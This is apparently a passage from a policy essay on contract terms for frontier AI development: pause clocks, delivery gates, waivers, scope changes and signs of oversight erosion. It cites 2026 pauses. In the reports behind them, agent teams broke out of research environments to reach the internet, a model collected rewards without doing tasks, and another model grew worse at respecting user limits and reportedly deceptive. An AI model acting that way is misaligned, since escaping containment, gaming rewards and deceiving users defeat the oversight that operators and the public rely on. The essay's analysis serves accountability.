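The September incident led to a broader stop. OpenAI halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found flaws that let them reach the live internet.

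Anthropic's pauses, described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), varied even more. In February it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model, which had begun to collect rewards without doing the tasks properly. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks, and readmitted those only after repair. After the summer's incidents it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Requiring permission for each pause would make small corrections like the one in February harder. A contract could let the laboratory stop the clock for up to a week on its own authority, provided it told the evaluators the next day and they could later disallow the time.

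In November, Anthropic put off the first and longest stage of training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The company wanted better security and alignment before it began. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that no incident had prompted the delay of at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The training gate is meant to protect the decision to delay, which should not depend on something having already gone wrong.

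No reported contract attached a delivery bonus to any of these models, so we can only infer what one would have done. The table is based on the running example's rate of 5 a month and the assumption that each day of pause delays delivery by a day.

| Pause | Length | Fee lost if the clock keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning, summer | Two weeks | 2.3 |
| OpenAI, most capable models, September | 11 days | 1.8 |
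| Anthropic, next model, from November | At least six weeks | At least 6.9 |

These sums are modest, and a fixed bonus for meeting a date would have done more damage. If a contract paid 40 for delivery by 31 October and nothing afterwards, a two-week pause would cost nothing to a laboratory with three weeks to spare and 40 to one with only a week to spare, so the laboratory under the most time pressure would have the strongest reason not to pause.

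OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in September. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at completing difficult tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that for safety and alignment "there's a trade-off" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

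Suppose the improvement had added five capability points and the decline had removed two safety points. Under the weighted formula that paid 4 for each safety point, release would have earned the laboratory a net 2, plus the fixed October bonus of 40. Under the illustrative schedule, the model would fail the delivery gate, the clock would stop for the repair, and the laboratory could still earn its 80 with a later version. Shelving a model doesn't waste all the work, either. OpenAI will use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

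The two companies paused without any such clause, although pausing set them back somewhat. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Both companies were preparing to go public when OpenAI slowed down in August, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggested that their different responses might put their releases on different timetables. Anthropic's listing in November raised $81 billion, about a thousand times the target fee in the running example, so stopping the clock would probably not decide whether a chief executive orders a pause. It might matter more to the managers in charge of the public project, if the company judges them by the fee the project earns.

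A contract could still fix two weaknesses of these voluntary pauses. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, so outsiders can't check the delay. A signed contract would record that date. A contract would also be harder to abandon than a pledge. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic had once promised to pause if a model's capabilities outran its control, then withdrew the promise in February. Anthropic could not withdraw a contract term without the project's agreement.

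The evaluators need criteria for deciding when a pause ends. Anthropic set strict exit criteria for the teams it moved onto security work in the spring, and a project could write similar criteria before each pause begins. The evaluators should then check the repairs themselves. In October, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

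### Delays caused by the buyer and changes of scope

Suppose the project supplies chips two months late and the waiting staff cost 20. Unless the contracting officer adjusts the targets, the laboratory loses 10 for time and 4 for cost through no fault of its own. The officer should move the target date back by two months and raise the target cost by 20. If the laboratory spent one of those months on approved safety tests, the officer should count that month only once.

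The contract also needs a rule for slow decisions. It might give the evaluators ten working days to answer a request to start the main run. If they miss the deadline, the schedule clock should stop until they answer. Their silence should never count as approval, because the run could then start just because an evaluator was too busy to respond.

A change of scope, unlike an overrun, is a reason to adjust the targets and the fee. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the Department of Defense allows the fee to change only if the buyer changes the requirement, and the same principle suits a formula. If the project asks for a feature that should cost 50 and take a month, it can raise the target cost to 1,020, move the date by a month and add 4 to the target fee, which is 8 per cent of the added cost. The fee limits should rise by 4 too.

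Each change gives the laboratory another chance to pad its estimate. If it persuades the project that the feature will cost 70, it gains 4 through cost sharing and another 1.6 in target fee. If changes raised the target of 970 by 58.1 per cent, the average Belden found, the final target would be above 1,500, and how well officials priced the changes could matter more than the original formula.

Changes to the specification can also create hazards. If a model was originally specified only to answer questions and is now required to act on the internet, the project needs a longer list of tests and a new safety case. The parties should agree on both before they agree on the price.

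### Waivers, resets and disputed scores

A project may badly need a model that scored 89 and so failed the gate. A waiver could let the project use the model for a limited purpose and period, but it should not release the fee. The laboratory would still receive only 20 until it repaired the model and passed the gate. It would therefore have much less reason to lobby for a waiver, and officials could grant one in an emergency without paying 60.

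Resetting the target cost is harder to do well. With a target of 970, the fee reaches its minimum at a cost of 1,270. If the forecast is 1,350, moving the target there with a target fee of 20 would restore the incentive to control costs. But a laboratory that then finished at 1,270 would earn 36 instead of 20, so the project would have forgiven part of the overrun. The project might ask for a minimum fee of zero in return. The contract could allow one such reset and require the same independent approval as for a waiver. A reset should not change the gates or the escrow.

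Many disputes over scores will be about wording. The Department of Defense tells its officials that American tribunals generally read an ambiguous term against whoever drafted it, unless the ambiguity is obvious from the document itself. If the project drafts a gate that requires "adequate" containment, a laboratory that reasonably interprets the word differently may win the dispute. The schedule should instead specify the tests, harness, number of attempts, averaging method and rounding.

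Some scores will fall close to the threshold however the contract is worded. With the measurement error assumed earlier, a model whose true score is 89 has a 16 per cent chance of averaging 90 over four tests. If the laboratory could demand four more tests and keep the better set, that chance would rise to 29 per cent. If the evaluators always ran both sets and averaged all eight results, it would fall to about 8 per cent. The evaluators should therefore average every valid result, use fresh questions for the second set, and have a second team score it. Until the dispute is settled, the fee should stay in escrow and the project should not use the model. If the laboratory wins, the time spent on the dispute should not count against it.

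### Signs of erosion

A formula can become less effective through decisions that each look reasonable. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about training environments as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. A project should track how many warnings its laboratory dismisses and who dismisses them.

The timing of requests can be more informative than their content. Safety pauses may cluster in months when the laboratory is behind schedule, or proposed changes may arrive just as the cost forecast approaches 1,270. The safety account may also grow while ordinary engineering costs fall by a similar amount. Tech Trenches similarly complains that Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research exempts safety work and lets the company decide what counts as safety work. In the contract,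 the evaluators should decide this.

Other things to watch for are safety scores that repeatedly fall just above 90, a shorter list of required tests, and a less thorough search for hazards.

The project could check most of this at once by calculating the laboratory's expected fee each quarter under both the current terms and the terms both sides originally signed. If the original terms would pay 35 and the current ones 75, changes, pauses, resets and waivers account for the difference of 40. Some of that may be fair, such as relief for chips that arrived late. The members of a joint project could ask for the reason behind each part of the difference while there was still time to object.
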